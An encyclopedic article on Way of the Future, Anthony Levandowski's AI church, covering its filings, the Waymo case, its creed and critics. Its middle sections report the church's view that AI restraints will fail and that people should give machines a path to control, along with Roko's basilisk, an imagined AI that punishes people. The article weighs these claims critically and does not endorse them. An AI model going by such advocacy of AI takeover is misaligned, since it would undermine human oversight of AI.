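# Way of the Future, Anthony Levandowski's church of artificial intelligence

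## How the church was founded and became known

Way of the Future was a religious organisation devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). The engineer Anthony Levandowski, who helped to start Google's self-driving car project, founded it in California in September 2015. According to its founding papers, its purpose was to bring about and worship a "Godhead" based on AI, the divine being that the church expected AI to become. Wired magazine revealed the church's existence in September 2017. Levandowski dissolved it at the end of 2020 and announced in 2023 that he was starting it again.

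By the time anyone wrote about the church, Levandowski was already notorious as the engineer in the Uber lawsuit. The first headlines introduced him that way, and the church came across as an odd detail of the case.

### Levandowski and the Waymo case

According to Gizmodo Australia, an early obsession with robots led Levandowski to the University of California, Berkeley, and then to the Grand Challenge, a driverless vehicle contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. He entered a riderless motorcycle. He spent nearly nine years at Google and worked on its self-driving cars from 2009. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019) describes him as a founding member of that group. Google paid him about $127 million for this work, according to court documents cited in a TechCrunch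 report that Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Closes His Church of AI* (2021) excerpts.

In early 2016 Levandowski left Google to start Otto, a self-driving truck company, with three other Google veterans: Lior Ron, Claire Delaunay and Don Burnette. Uber bought Otto that August, according to The Drive, and Levandowski took charge of Uber's own self-driving programme.

Google had meanwhile spun its car project out as a separate company, Waymo. In February 2017 Waymo sued Uber and Otto for patent infringement and theft of trade secrets. Its complaint alleged that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files shortly before he resigned, including circuit-board designs for lidar, the laser sensors that driverless cars use to map their surroundings (Fortune, 2017). Waymo did not name him as a defendant, though the case centred on his actions. A judge ordered him to hand over evidence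 and testimony. He invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself, and Uber fired him on 30 May 2017 (Nusca, 2017). Uber and Waymo later settled for $245 million.

In the criminal case, which took longer, a grand jury indicted Levandowski in August 2019. On 4 August 2020 he pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft. That count concerned a single internal document tracking the Google team's progress, which he admitted downloading to benefit himself and Uber. Prosecutors had also shown the court evidence of thousands of other downloads, and Judge William Alsup called the theft the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution to Waymo, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The prison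 term was to begin once the risk from COVID-19 had subsided, but President Donald Trump gave Levandowski a full pardon on 20 January 2021, before it had started. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) listed the investor Peter Thiel among the pardon's supporters.

Levandowski founded the church while he was still a Google engineer, before Otto existed and some 17 months before Waymo's lawsuit. Some coverage got this wrong. Gizmodo Australia said he founded it to keep himself busy after Uber fired him, though he had founded it nearly two years earlier. It also suggested that the church was a convenient way to avoid talking about the lawsuit. That could explain why he gave a long interview about the church in November 2017, but not why he founded it.

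### What the 2015 filing created

Levandowski's church was a nonprofit religious corporation, a form California uses for corporations that operate a church or exist primarily or exclusively for religious purposes. A founder creates one by filing articles of incorporation with the state, according to the California Secretary of State's *Instructions for Completing the Articles of Incorporation of a Nonprofit Religious Corporation*. The church's state filings named Levandowski as president and chief executive.

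The church seems to have done nothing at first. Its federal tax return for 2015 lists no charitable activities, and every dollar amount on it is zero, according to Siviq, a website of nonprofit data that reproduces the return field by field.

For its first months, the church consisted of a name, some officers and a one-sentence statement of purpose. *The Self-Driving Car Engineer Uber Fired After Google Sued Worships AI* (Hackett, 2017) quotes the statement from the California papers, which said the church would "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and, by understanding and worshipping this Godhead, contribute to "the betterment of society".

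The church gave a second version of its mission in papers it filed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to gain recognition as a religious organisation. The papers described the mission as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", which people would develop "through computer hardware and software".

The two sentences commit the church to different work, though they sound alike. In the California sentence, the church itself will "develop" as well as "promote", which on a plain reading means helping to build the Godhead, or at least paying for someone to build it. The church's goal is to improve society through worship.

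The federal sentence doesn't specify who would build the Godhead, so a church could satisfy it by preparing people for a machine made by Google or anyone else. "Acceptance" is new, and it involves work with people rather than computers. Worship has become a goal in its own right, and the betterment of society no longer appears in the part that reporters quoted. The church may have emphasized worship so that the IRS would treat it as a religion, but this is a guess, and Levandowski may simply have changed his mind between 2015 and 2017. In both versions, the church worships a Godhead that nobody has built yet.

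Accounts of the church often confuse the two texts. PJ Media's *Ex-Google Executive Registers First Church of AI With IRS* (2017) quotes the California sentence and attributes it to IRS documents. PJ Media may have mixed up the documents, or the federal filing may have included a copy of the state one. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) attributes the federal sentence to the article that first revealed the church, but that article quoted the California sentence.

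### The officers, and one who said he had not known

The 2015 return names three officers and gives the average hours that each devoted to the post:

| Officer | Title on the return | Hours a week | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | Dean | 5 | $0 |
| John Gardner | Secretary | 3 | $0 |
| Lior Ron | Treasurer/CEO | 3 | $0 |

All three share the church's address in Walnut Creek, east of San Francisco. Gardner kept the books. Ron is Lior Ron, who co-founded Otto.

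The form deserves some suspicion. It lists Ron as chief executive, but the California papers list Levandowski in that post, and "CEO" next to "Treasurer" may be a slip for "CFO", chief financial officer. It also lists a combined eleven hours of work a week for the officers, in a year for which it reports no activity. Those hours look like figures entered to fill a box on the form. An outside accountant signed it under a power of attorney on 30 October 2017, 22 months after the end of 2015, the year it covers, and about a month after the church had become news.

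On 2 October 2017 Alan Ohnsman reported in Forbes that Ron, then still an Uber executive, said he had not known about his role in the church. Four weeks later the accountant still signed the return with Ron's name on it.

The return does not disprove Ron's denial, since he did not sign it and nothing on it shows that he had agreed to serve. He had a reason to deny involvement, because his employer was fighting a lawsuit over Levandowski's conduct and had fired Levandowski four months earlier. But an officer of a corporation with no money or activity could easily go two years without hearing of his appointment. His denial is believable, and if it is true, the three hours a week listed beside his name are false. Levandowski would then be the only one of the three whose involvement is supported by more than paperwork.

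### September and November 2017

Reporter Mark Harris discovered the church in state filings that no one had reported before. His article, published on Wednesday 27 September 2017, was largely a profile of Levandowski and his rise in Silicon Valley. Business Insider India's *The engineer at the center of a bombshell Uber lawsuit* credits the article to Backchannel, while most other outlets credit it to Wired. Dills (2017), in *Worship the robots*, reproduces its opening, which places Levandowski "firmly on the side of the machines" on the day that computers surpass people.

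Other outlets followed within a day or so, with little to go on beyond the church's name (which Business Insider India misreported as "Way to the Future"), its founding date, Levandowski's title and the sentence of purpose. Hackett acknowledged that not much was known about the organisation. With so few facts available, writers turned to the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines surpass humans and change becomes hard to foresee. Business Insider India suggested that a religion of AI was less far-fetched than it seemed, because Elon Musk of Tesla and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank believed in the Singularity too. Edelstein (2017), in *Turns Out Former Uber/Waymo Engineer Anthony Levandowski Founded His Own Church*, took Levandowski to believe that the rise of a superior AI would be a good thing. This was a fair guess, but as of September Levandowski had not explained himself in public.

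The September profile contained one piece of testimony about his motives, from an engineer who had worked with him and is not named in the quoted passage. The engineer said that Levandowski had talked about robots taking over the world in a military sense and about starting a new country on an island. Gizmodo Australia repeated the remarks as a sign that Levandowski was serious about the church, but they are one colleague's memory of conversations, and the engineer does not mention a church in the quoted passage.

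Harris then interviewed Levandowski for three hours, and Wired published the result on 15 November 2017. It was Levandowski's first public account of the church's purpose. He expected AI to become so much more intelligent than people that "god" would be the fitting word for it, and he wanted humanity to be on good terms with it when that happened. He told Harris that he had deliberately chosen a church over a company or a think tank, that it was not a prank, and that he would take no salary. He refused to answer questions about the lawsuit.

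By then the church also had a website, which described its aim as a peaceful handover of the planet from people to "people + 'machines'". According to PJ Media, the church gave Levandowski the title of "Dean" in its IRS papers and promised to hold workshops and educational programmes around the San Francisco Bay Area before the end of the year.

### When the church became tax-exempt

The record conflicts on the church's filings with the IRS. Hackett and Edelstein both wrote on 28 September 2017 that the church had not yet applied to the IRS for tax-exempt status, but both were following Harris's article, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be. Seven weeks later, Gizmodo Australia and PJ Media both described papers that the church had filed with the IRS.

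The church had probably applied for tax exemption by September, and the reporters were probably working from an out-of-date record. An application in October or early November would reconcile the sources more simply, but it fits poorly with the tax return. When the accountant signed the return on 30 October, it already had a mark in the box for a private foundation exempt under section 501(c)(3), the part of the US tax code that covers charities and religious bodies. If the September reports were right, the church had about a month to apply and be approved. The promise of workshops later in 2017 also fits papers from the spring or summer better than papers from October.

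That is an inference, and the mark in the box is the church's own description of itself, not a ruling by the IRS. None of these reports gives a date for the application or its approval, but they indicate that the church was presenting itself as exempt by the end of October 2017 and had applied by mid-November. It was still filing as a private foundation for 2020, the year it closed.

Dills reports that Levandowski said the church was not a tax dodge. The return supports this for 2015, at least, because the corporation had no income and therefore no tax to avoid.

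## What the church believed and planned to do

In the papers he filed, Levandowski committed the church to a Godhead but gave no reason to expect one. He gave his reasons in a November 2017 interview with Wired and on the church's website, which Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* described as a one-page manifesto. An undated forum post, *way of the future or artificial intelligence as a religion*, appears to reproduce the whole page. The copy is probably faithful, because it matches almost word for word the passages quoted in Eternity News and in Graziosi's *Alexander Levandowski* (2021).

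Put together, the interview and the website amount to an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Machines will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody can stop it.
2. A machine that intelligent deserves the name of god.
3. Control of the planet will pass to it, at least in part.
4. How people behave now will affect how it treats them.
5. So people should prepare for the machine and honour it.

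The copied page of the church's website never mentions a god, a Godhead or worship. The church wrote there that it believed in science and that supernatural powers do not exist. The religious terms come from the filings and the interview, and a visitor would not have learned from the page that the church meant to worship anything.

### Machines smarter than people

The church reasoned that evolution had produced one kind of intelligence, but that nothing about intelligence requires biology. It therefore expected engineers to eventually recreate intelligence in machines. They could then tune, manufacture and scale it past the brain's limits, such as thinking slowly and copying information slowly and with errors. Levandowski told Wired that 99.9 percent of people would call this science fiction but that it was "guaranteed to happen", according to Tech.co's *There Is Now a Religion for Artificial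 Intelligence*.

The point about biology shows only that such a machine is possible. The church considered its arrival guaranteed because whoever develops machine intelligence stands to make so much money in the short term that nobody will hold it back. That is a good reason to doubt that one company or country would stop alone, but it doesn't rule out an agreement among many. Governments have restricted profitable products before, including the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The guarantee is also hard to reconcile with another belief on the same page, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

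The church was vague about when machines would surpass people. It wrote on its website that this would happen "relatively soon," then cautioned a few paragraphs later that it might take a very long time.

Gizmodo Australia pointed out that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were also urging the world to prepare for machines that overtake human intelligence. But they wanted people to work on controlling such machines, and Levandowski thought control was hopeless.

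### Does intelligence make a god?

Levandowski told Wired that what engineers were going to create "will effectively be a god", a remark quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Highly Influential Ex-Google Engineer Is Starting His Own Artificial Intelligence Church*. He asked what else anyone would call "something a billion times smarter than the smartest human", though he did not mean a god that makes lightning or hurricanes.

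No scale exists on which one mind could score a billion times higher than another, so the number can only mean "incomparably smarter". Even such a machine would lack most of what Jews, Christians and Muslims mean by God, who in their belief made the world and is good. The machine would be a product of the world, and Levandowski openly worried about how it would behave. Brian C. Wilson, a historian of American religion, said in TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* that such a machine would also need something transcendent about it, and asked what wisdom it would offer.

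The Greek gods are a closer match. They were born, had limits, and often behaved badly, and people made offerings partly to keep their favor. On that model, "effectively a god" means something so far above people that people depend on its goodwill.

People depend on whatever has power over them, and intelligence isn't the same as power. A superintelligence sealed inside a computer would be just as smart as one that could act on the world, but nobody would need its goodwill. So a machine can only be called a god if it also takes control. CathNews NZ's *Former Google engineer’s AI church* (2023) reported that by 2023 Levandowski was describing things that could "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". That description is much closer to the traditional attributes of a god than intelligence alone.

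### The Transition

Levandowski preferred the word "Transition" to "Singularity", according to Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church*. His term refers to who is in charge rather than how capable machines become.

Levandowski's two accounts of the outcome differ somewhat. On the website, control passes from people to people and machines together, but in the interview the machine rules, and Levandowski hoped it would decide that "Humans should still have rights, even though I'm in charge". Eternity News described the website's handover as one from people to machines, which fits the interview but leaves out that people would share control.

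Levandowski also left it unclear whether he was predicting the Transition or recommending it. He predicted to Wired that restraints would fail because the machine would be "stronger than any chains you could put on". But on its website, the church asked people to think about giving machines a path to being in charge, and suggested that machines might look after the planet better than people had. Machines would need that path only if they couldn't take over without people's help, and people could then refuse it or open only part of it.

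The prediction has some basis, because a much smarter system might trick or hack its way past any restraint. But greater intelligence doesn't by itself put a system in charge. Politicians take advice from people who know far more than they do and still make the decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the church as an extreme case among movements that favour letting AI succeed humanity, and warns that such an ideology could persuade people to let AIs set humanity's goals. That could happen without any AI escaping its restraints.

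### Pets, livestock and gifted children

Levandowski accepted that the machine would decide how it evolved, "but at least we can decide how we act around it", as Business Insider quoted him. He hoped it would see people "as its beloved elders that it respects and takes care of". All of the church's practical advice depended on this hope.

Levandowski also compared humans to animals. "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" he asked Wired. People give pets food, medical care and entertainment, he said, but they don't do the same for an animal that bites and barks at them. This is a bad analogy for his purpose. Cows and sheep are mostly docile, but people still eat them, because what happens to an animal depends mainly on what its owner wants from it.

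He also compared AI to a child who might do bad things. Parents don't lock such a child up, he said, but let it play with others, encourage it and try to fix the problem. He admitted this might not work with a machine, but thought people who were aggressive towards it could not expect it to be friendly "when the tables are turned". Gizmodo Australia's writer replied that parents don't worship a difficult child either, and that they set boundaries. More fundamentally, children respond to kindness because humans are born with the capacity for attachment, while a machine has it only if its makers manage to put it there.

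On this point, Levandowski disagrees with much of AI safety, the field that works on preventing harm from advanced AI. Many of its researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system's capability and its goals are separate matters. They use "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and in principle a system with any level of skill could have almost any goal. For example, making a chess program much better at chess doesn't make it care about its opponents' welfare.

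A standard example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to solve a very hard mathematical problem. It might convert the whole Earth into computing equipment, because more computers would help. It would have no grudge against people, and it would not matter whether they had been polite to it. Most other goals would also give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so the work of making it safe has to be done before it is built. LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk*, an article on a discussion site founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, divides this work, known as the AI control problem, into two questions: how people can give such systems safe goals, and how they can be confident in the systems' reasoning.

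If the orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligence would value worship only if its goals happened to include being worshipped. In his reported remarks, Levandowski gives no reason to expect that. He gives reasons to be friendly to the machine but doesn't explain why people should worship it.

Repayment is a little more plausible. People return favours partly out of gratitude and partly because they may need help again. Engineers might manage to build something like gratitude into a machine. The expectation of needing help would last only while the machine needed people, and a machine as capable as the one Levandowski described might not need them for long.

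### The case for Levandowski

Levandowski's position is easier to defend without the worship. Training shapes the goals of a machine that learns from human writing and behaviour, so the way people treat it during development could become part of what it learns. The church's website compared AI to a gifted child whom people should "teach right from wrong", a vague description of what many AI safety researchers also want. On this reading, Levandowski agrees with them that an AI's goals matter but disagrees about how to shape them.

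Levandowski also had a fair point about restraining a superintelligence. The restraints would have to work every time, against something smarter than the people who designed them. Anyone who expects them to fail eventually should put a lot of effort into shaping the machine's character. But the church gave no method for teaching a machine right from wrong, or for checking that it had learned. Restraints at least give people time to check, and the church wanted to do without them.

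The best argument on the website is for machine rights. The church observed that people had extended their idea of rights to both sexes, to minorities and to animals, and it proposed that machines should have rights too once they showed signs of intelligence, which it admitted it had yet to define. People usually defend animals on the ground that they can suffer, so intelligence may be the wrong test. But if a machine could be harmed, people would owe it decent treatment whether or not it ever repaid them, so the argument holds even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

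Levandowski can claim some academic support for treating religion as relevant to intelligent machines. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Knox College, argues that lessons from the study of human religions can help guide the acceptance of such machines into a shared society, though his argument does not extend to worshipping them.

### The list of helpers and Roko's basilisk

The church said on its website that it "may be important for machines to see who is friendly to their cause", which sounds more like a warning than a belief. It planned to keep track of what people had done to help the Transition, and for how long.

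The idea resembles Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in July 2010. Roko imagined a superintelligence that wanted the best for humanity and so wanted to exist as soon as possible. It might punish people who had known about the dangers facing humanity but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them, because people who foresaw the punishment would give more. The thought experiment is named after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put a person at risk.

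LessWrong explains the mechanism with two characters: Alice, who lives now, and Bob, an AI that will exist later. If Alice knows exactly how Bob makes decisions, she knows whether he will punish her for not paying, and this can affect her choice before he exists. But once Bob exists, Alice has already paid or not paid. In causal decision theory, the standard account, an agent considers only what its choice can cause, so Bob has no reason to use resources to punish her. Roko relied on rival theories, including one of Yudkowsky's, in which Bob can treat his decision as linked to Alice's accurate prediction of it.

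Most LessWrong users who discussed the argument rejected it. Even under the rival theories, Bob would do best if Alice believed the threat and he then didn't carry it out. Carrying it out would be worthwhile only if Alice knew Bob well enough to rule out a bluff, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth had that kind of knowledge. He also argued that Alice should refuse to give in to blackmail, which would leave Bob with no reason to try it.

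In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein discusses the church and Roko's basilisk as two cases of belief in a powerful artificial god. Axios also connected them, though it described the basilisk as a machine that might travel back in time, which Roko's argument doesn't require.

Levandowski's idea and Roko's both ask people to act now for the sake of a machine that doesn't exist yet, on the assumption that it will find out what they did. They also share a weakness, which is that by the time the machine can reward or punish anyone, people have already either helped or not. The machine could learn from the church's list what people did, but the list wouldn't give it a reason to reward or punish them. Roko tried to supply a reason, while Levandowski seems to have assumed that the machine would feel grateful or resentful much as a person would.

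But Roko's AI would demand money, while the church wrote that nobody needed to donate or know how to program. The church thought superintelligence was coming anyway and wanted help making the handover peaceful, so it could call the machine inevitable and still ask everyone to pitch in. It also offered people care from the machine and only hinted that they might be treated like livestock, whereas Roko's basilisk is about punishment.

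They also lead to opposite conclusions. Roko thought the argument showed that people should never build such an AI, though editors at RationalWiki misread it as an advertisement for Yudkowsky's AI programme, according to LessWrong. Levandowski did want to win people over to the machine, and he thought that trying to stop it was both futile and wrong.

### The church on paper

Levandowski chose a church because he wanted to spread a belief. "The idea needs to spread before the technology," he told Wired, as quoted by Tech.co. He called the church the way to spread "the gospel" and asked believers to start conversations with others. This follows from the creed, because if the machine's attitude depends on how people in general behave towards it, persuading many people matters more than building a good product. A think tank's reports would reach too few of them. In 2023 he gave another reason,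 that AI would meet many of the expectations people have of religion, according to DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church* (2023).

Levandowski planned many of the usual parts of a church. Business Insider reported that it would have a gospel called The Manual, public worship ceremonies and "probably" a building. The Daily Caller News Foundation took the gospel's title as a play on the instruction manual that comes with a gadget. The Hustle's *Anthony Levandowski wants to start a futuristic religion… seriously* added that to build a membership, the church would seek out industry leaders and "laypersons", which probably meant people who don't work in AI.

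The church also intended to pay for research to help create its god, according to The Hustle. Of the church's two statements of purpose, the federal one did not specify who would build the Godhead, but the research plan suggests that Levandowski still wanted the church to help. Paying for research could also bring the machine sooner, a role the church's website didn't mention when it described preparing people for the machine.

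Very little of this seems to have happened. In November 2017 TechNewsWorld could identify only one member, the Dean. When the church closed, Graziosi wrote that it had never had a physical location and did not appear to have held regular meetings or rituals. Robitzki, in *Artificial Intelligence-Worshipping Church Officially Shuts Down*, wrote without qualification that it had no rituals or gatherings. Both relied on the same TechCrunch report, so they count as one source, and Graziosi's more careful wording allows for the possibility of a workshop or two. Neither mentions a finished Manual, a membership roll or a list of helpers. The one-page website is the closest thing to scripture that any of this coverage quotes.

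## How journalists, believers and scholars responded

Most of the first journalists to write about the church treated it as a joke. Solon (2017), in *Deus ex machina*, a report for The Guardian, listed Levandowski's inventions and presented a religion as "the next logical project" for such an engineer. Jalopnik's *The Guy At The Center Of The Google-Uber Lawsuit* grouped the church with other Silicon Valley oddities, such as microdosing and rollerblades in business meetings. Live Science's *Church that Worships AI God May Be the Way of the Future* suggested that the state's paperwork had offered no option for "High Priest".

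Nobody from the church answered Solon's questions. Candi Cann, who teaches comparative religion at Baylor University, warned in the Live Science article that any theory about Levandowski's motives rested on one document. Some writers suspected a joke or a publicity stunt, others suspected a way to shelter money, and a few thought he was sincere.

### A joke, a tax shelter or a faith

Brean (2017), in *All Hail The Godbot*, wrote that Levandowski might have founded the church as a prank, a scam or a tax dodge, or because he truly hoped for a "Godbot". Brean did not choose between these explanations. In the version that The Aquila Report reposted, he was doubtful because the religion had no building, worshippers, doctrine, scripture or rituals.

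An empty church could be a joke or a sincere project that its founder never got round to. Publicity is a weaker explanation, at least for the founding, because the church came to light only when Harris went through state filings two years later. Levandowski told Harris that it was no prank. A prankster would say the same, but Levandowski would have had to keep up the joke with a journalist for three hours. By 2018, The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* was assuring readers that the church was not a joke.

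The Humanist suspected that Levandowski's motive was money and grouped him with the con artists who profit from religion. It cited Google's allegation in court filings that he had secretly started driverless-car businesses through shell companies while he worked there, as well as his refusal to testify. It also repeated speculation that a church would protect him from IRS audits.

US law does make churches harder to audit, because a senior Treasury official must first have reasonable grounds, recorded in writing, to suspect a problem. But that rule protects a church's own books and would not have stopped the IRS from auditing Levandowski himself. The suspicion that he set up a tax shelter is plausible, given that he took his employer's files, but it rests on his character because the article gives no figures for the church's money.

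Tech.co, by contrast, took Levandowski's refusal of a salary as a sign that he really wanted to spread the word about AI. This is also weak evidence, because Google had already made him rich and he didn't need wages from a church.

A remark by Levandowski that The Humanist quotes with some scorn is better evidence of his sincerity. He said that if people persecuted the church enough, it might be justified in "having its own country". His unnamed former colleague had already recalled him talking about a new country on an island. That story sounded like gossip in September 2017, but Levandowski's own remark makes it easier to believe. Together, the two accounts suggest that he had been considering such ideas for some time, whatever he expected to come of them.

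*Silicon Valley's Religious Drive*, in The New Republic, said it was quite possible that Levandowski was sincere, and that the church could be an elaborate tax scam and still be a religion, since people sincerely believe in Scientology. That argument applies to religions with followers, who can be sincere whatever the founder's motives. In 2017 Levandowski's church had no known followers, so only his own sincerity could be assessed.

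Elon Musk cared less about Levandowski's motive. The Humanist quotes him as putting Levandowski on a list of people who "should absolutely *not* be allowed to develop digital superintelligence". A sincere believer might worry Musk more than a tax dodger, who would have no reason to build a superintelligence.

### Christians and the charge of idolatry

Christian critics mostly took Levandowski at his word and accused him of idolatry, the worship of a thing that people have made. *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017), a post on the religious blog site Patheos, calls the church a textbook case. It describes a sequence that fits Levandowski's plan fairly well: people make a god with their own hands, become afraid of it, and then try to placate it, hoping that this will also let them control it.

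The blogger refers readers to Jeremiah 10 and Isaiah 44. In Isaiah, a man burns half a log to cook his dinner and bows down to a carving made from the other half. Jeremiah tells his readers not to fear idols, because they can do neither harm nor good. That description doesn't fit Levandowski's machine, which he wanted to honour because it would be able to do both.

But the blogger's last objection still holds. He writes that neither a carved idol nor an AI can "love, be righteous, or save". A machine could have all the power Levandowski expected and still not deserve worship, just as people may obey a dictator without owing him reverence. The post is less convincing when it calls the church "old-fashioned animism", because animists generally find spirits already present in trees, stones and animals, while Levandowski expected engineers to build his god.

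Christian Today's *Why Artificial Intelligence can never be the way* argues that technology cannot keep the promises people make for it, because only persons can make and keep promises. This assumes that the machine would not be a person, which Levandowski would have disputed, as he thought intelligent machines should have rights. The article also objects that any salvation through technology will go to the rich, and gives the price of freezing a body in the hope of later revival as nearly $40,000. That objection applies to the life-extension movement, which the article discusses at length, but not to a church that told people they needn't donate.

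Christopher Benek, a pastor in Florida and the founding chair of the Christian Transhumanist Association, was more welcoming of AI. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits. Benek told Solon that advanced AI is compatible with Christianity because it is another technology that people have created under God's guidance and can use for good or evil. He thought AI could "participate in Christ's redemptive purposes" if people gave it Christian values, and that even people who reject organised religion could accept the rule of treating others as they would like to be treated.

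Benek defended AI rather than Levandowski's church, and in the quoted remarks he says nothing in favour of worshipping a machine. He sees AI as serving God's purposes without replacing God, so his view is compatible with that of the blogger at Patheos. Like Levandowski, he hopes that people can teach a machine good values, but he also leaves open how they would do it. He put some of the blame on Christians, saying that the church "does a terrible job of reaching out to Silicon Valley types".

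Solon's other interviewee, Zoltan Istvan, went much further. A transhumanist who calls himself a "recovering Catholic", he expected a god based on AI to be more rational and more attractive than existing ones. Its great advantage, he said, was that "this God will actually exist". But the machine's existence was never the main issue for the people calling it an idol, since idols also exist.

In January 2025, the Vatican addressed AI and God in four paragraphs of *Antiqua et nova*, a document that Pope Francis approved. The paragraphs discuss people who turn to AI in search of meaning, and some "circles of scientists and futurists" who are optimistic about machines that match or surpass human intelligence. They do not mention Levandowski or his church, and nothing in them suggests that Way of the Future prompted them.

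The Vatican's charge is again idolatry. It argues that AI may be more seductive than the idols ridiculed in Psalm 115, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI speaks, or gives the illusion of speaking. Levandowski had seen the same feature as a selling point. Patheos quotes him as saying in the interview that "this time you will be able to talk to God, literally," and know that it is listening.

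The Vatican then argues that people who deify AI are worshipping humanity, because humans made the machine and trained it on human material. It says these people become enslaved to their own work. In 1841, the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach made a similar argument about God, whom he called a projection of human nature. The Vatican can apply the argument to AI but not to God because people made AI and, in Catholic belief, did not make God.

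This argument fits today's chatbots well because they learned from human writing, but it fits Levandowski's machine less well. He expected the machine to decide for itself how it would evolve, so it might eventually not resemble humanity much. For that case, the Vatican quotes the Book of Wisdom, where a man is better than the objects he worships because he has life and they never have. The dispute is therefore about whether a machine could ever be more than an object, and the Vatican would not accept intelligence alone as proof that it could.

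A secular humanist writing in The Humanist feared that a religion would make people automatically favour AI instead of weighing its good and bad parts. He also rejected machine rights except where they benefit humankind: "It's my species, and I'm sticking with it." By that test, animals would have no rights of their own either, which is a serious drawback. He also worried about a Godhead whose will reaches people through "a well-paid human expert". That is a reasonable concern in general, but Levandowski had said he would take no pay.

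### Machine gods in older religions and in fiction

Scholars of religion were less shocked. Cann called the church "a quintessential American religion" and compared it with Mormonism and Scientology, which also began in the United States and also look forward, Mormonism to other planets and Scientology to a modern kind of therapy. Of the world religions, she thought it felt most like Hinduism, where avatars of deities appear on Earth. But a Hindu avatar is a form taken by a god who already exists, while Levandowski's god would exist only once engineers had finished it. Cann doubted that the church was a religion yet, and preferred to call it a religious worldview from which new practices could emerge.

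*Deus ex Machina*, an essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School, points out an ambiguity in the sentence from the California filing. To "realize" a Godhead could mean to discover one that already exists or to build one. Levandowski later made clear in an interview that he meant building one, but the essay was written with only the September report available, and the filing alone supports either reading.

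The writer then looks for precedents for the church in science fiction. In one, Fredric Brown's story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers of the inhabited universe and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that now there is, and lightning strikes down the man who tries to switch it off. In such stories a computer becomes divine because it can take in more than any human mind, which is close to Levandowski's reason for using the word "god".

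The writer finds a closer match for the organisation itself in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909). People in the story live underground and depend on a vast Machine for food, music and company. They believe they have outgrown religion, but the main character, Vashti, venerates the Machine's instruction manual, and eventually everyone worships the Machine openly. (Levandowski later announced that his own scripture would be called The Manual.) The Machine isn't conscious and demands nothing, and a committee establishes the worship only because the citizens press for it.

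Levandowski predicted that machines would take control because nobody could restrain them. In Forster's story, people gradually hand control to a machine that has no wish to rule them, and then call it a god. Someone who fears that outcome would want people to stay able to live without the machine, and a church that encourages reverence for it works against that.

The Next Web's *The case for an artificially intelligent God* (2017) makes much the same prediction with less regret. Its author does not believe an AI can be a god, any more than an apple can be an orange, but he argues that worshipping one would still make sense as faith. People already trust translations and search results from systems that even their developers can't fully explain. Followers of an AI religion, he argues, would not care how their god was made and would "pray for answers and receive them". He found this plausible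 because he had himself stopped going to librarians for answers.

This argument is mostly about what people will do rather than what they should do. People trust a calculator because its answers prove correct when checked, which is closer to ordinary reliance than to faith. Their trust becomes more like faith when they rely on a system for questions where nobody can check the answer, such as how to live.

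Two weeks later, after the interview had appeared, the same writer responded to his own earlier piece in The Next Web's *Counterpoint* (2017). He wrote that machines want nothing, so they cannot care whether people worship them, and that even if they came to see people as pets, they would not care "whether we're good dogs or bad ones". He suggested that Levandowski build an AI that serves people well, which would help whether or not his theology was right.

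The conclusion about worship is sound, but "machines want nothing" is the wrong reason for it. A machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything. Worship would not affect the AI in the article's example, which turns the world into a paperclip factory, but that AI would still be dangerous.

### Epstein and the religion of technology

Several writers treated Levandowski as an example of something broader. Wiggins (2017), in *The Deity Electric*, a blog post about Solon's report, wondered whether technologists were finally admitting that scholars of religion had a point, since studies suggest that religion is part of being human. Solon cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that new technologies produce new religions, as farming produced different gods from hunting. The New Republic traced the church to a fear of death that people in Silicon Valley share with everyone else. That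 explanation fits the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hopes to merge with machines, better than Levandowski, whose reported creed offered decent treatment by a machine but no afterlife.

In *Tech Agnostic* (2024), Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, writes that Levandowski's church may be the "most formal attempt" to organise believers around fear of an all-powerful artificial god, but he considers Roko's basilisk the largest and most influential. He argues that both belong to a technology culture that keeps reproducing the parts of traditional religion: prophets, a coming paradise, damnation for some, and a longing for immortality. In his view, people evolved these patterns to cope with a life they cannot control, and engineers need them as much as anyone.

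"Formal" fits a church that had officers and tax papers but little else. "Fear" is more doubtful, because Levandowski mostly talked about hope, though he did hint at what might happen to people who annoyed the machine. Philosopher Charles Barbour also overstates the fear when he opens *Technology will never be a god*, a January 2025 review, by describing worship as perhaps the only way to avoid the machine god's "horrible wrath". Epstein tried repeatedly between 2018 and 2021 to ask Levandowski about the church but never got a reply.

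Epstein raises the objection to his own thesis that many people who imagine godlike machines may not be serious, and that few of them equate such an AI with the God of the Bible. In response, he cites Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who runs a supplement company in Utah. Cannon told him that the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity are "the same thing" in his mind.

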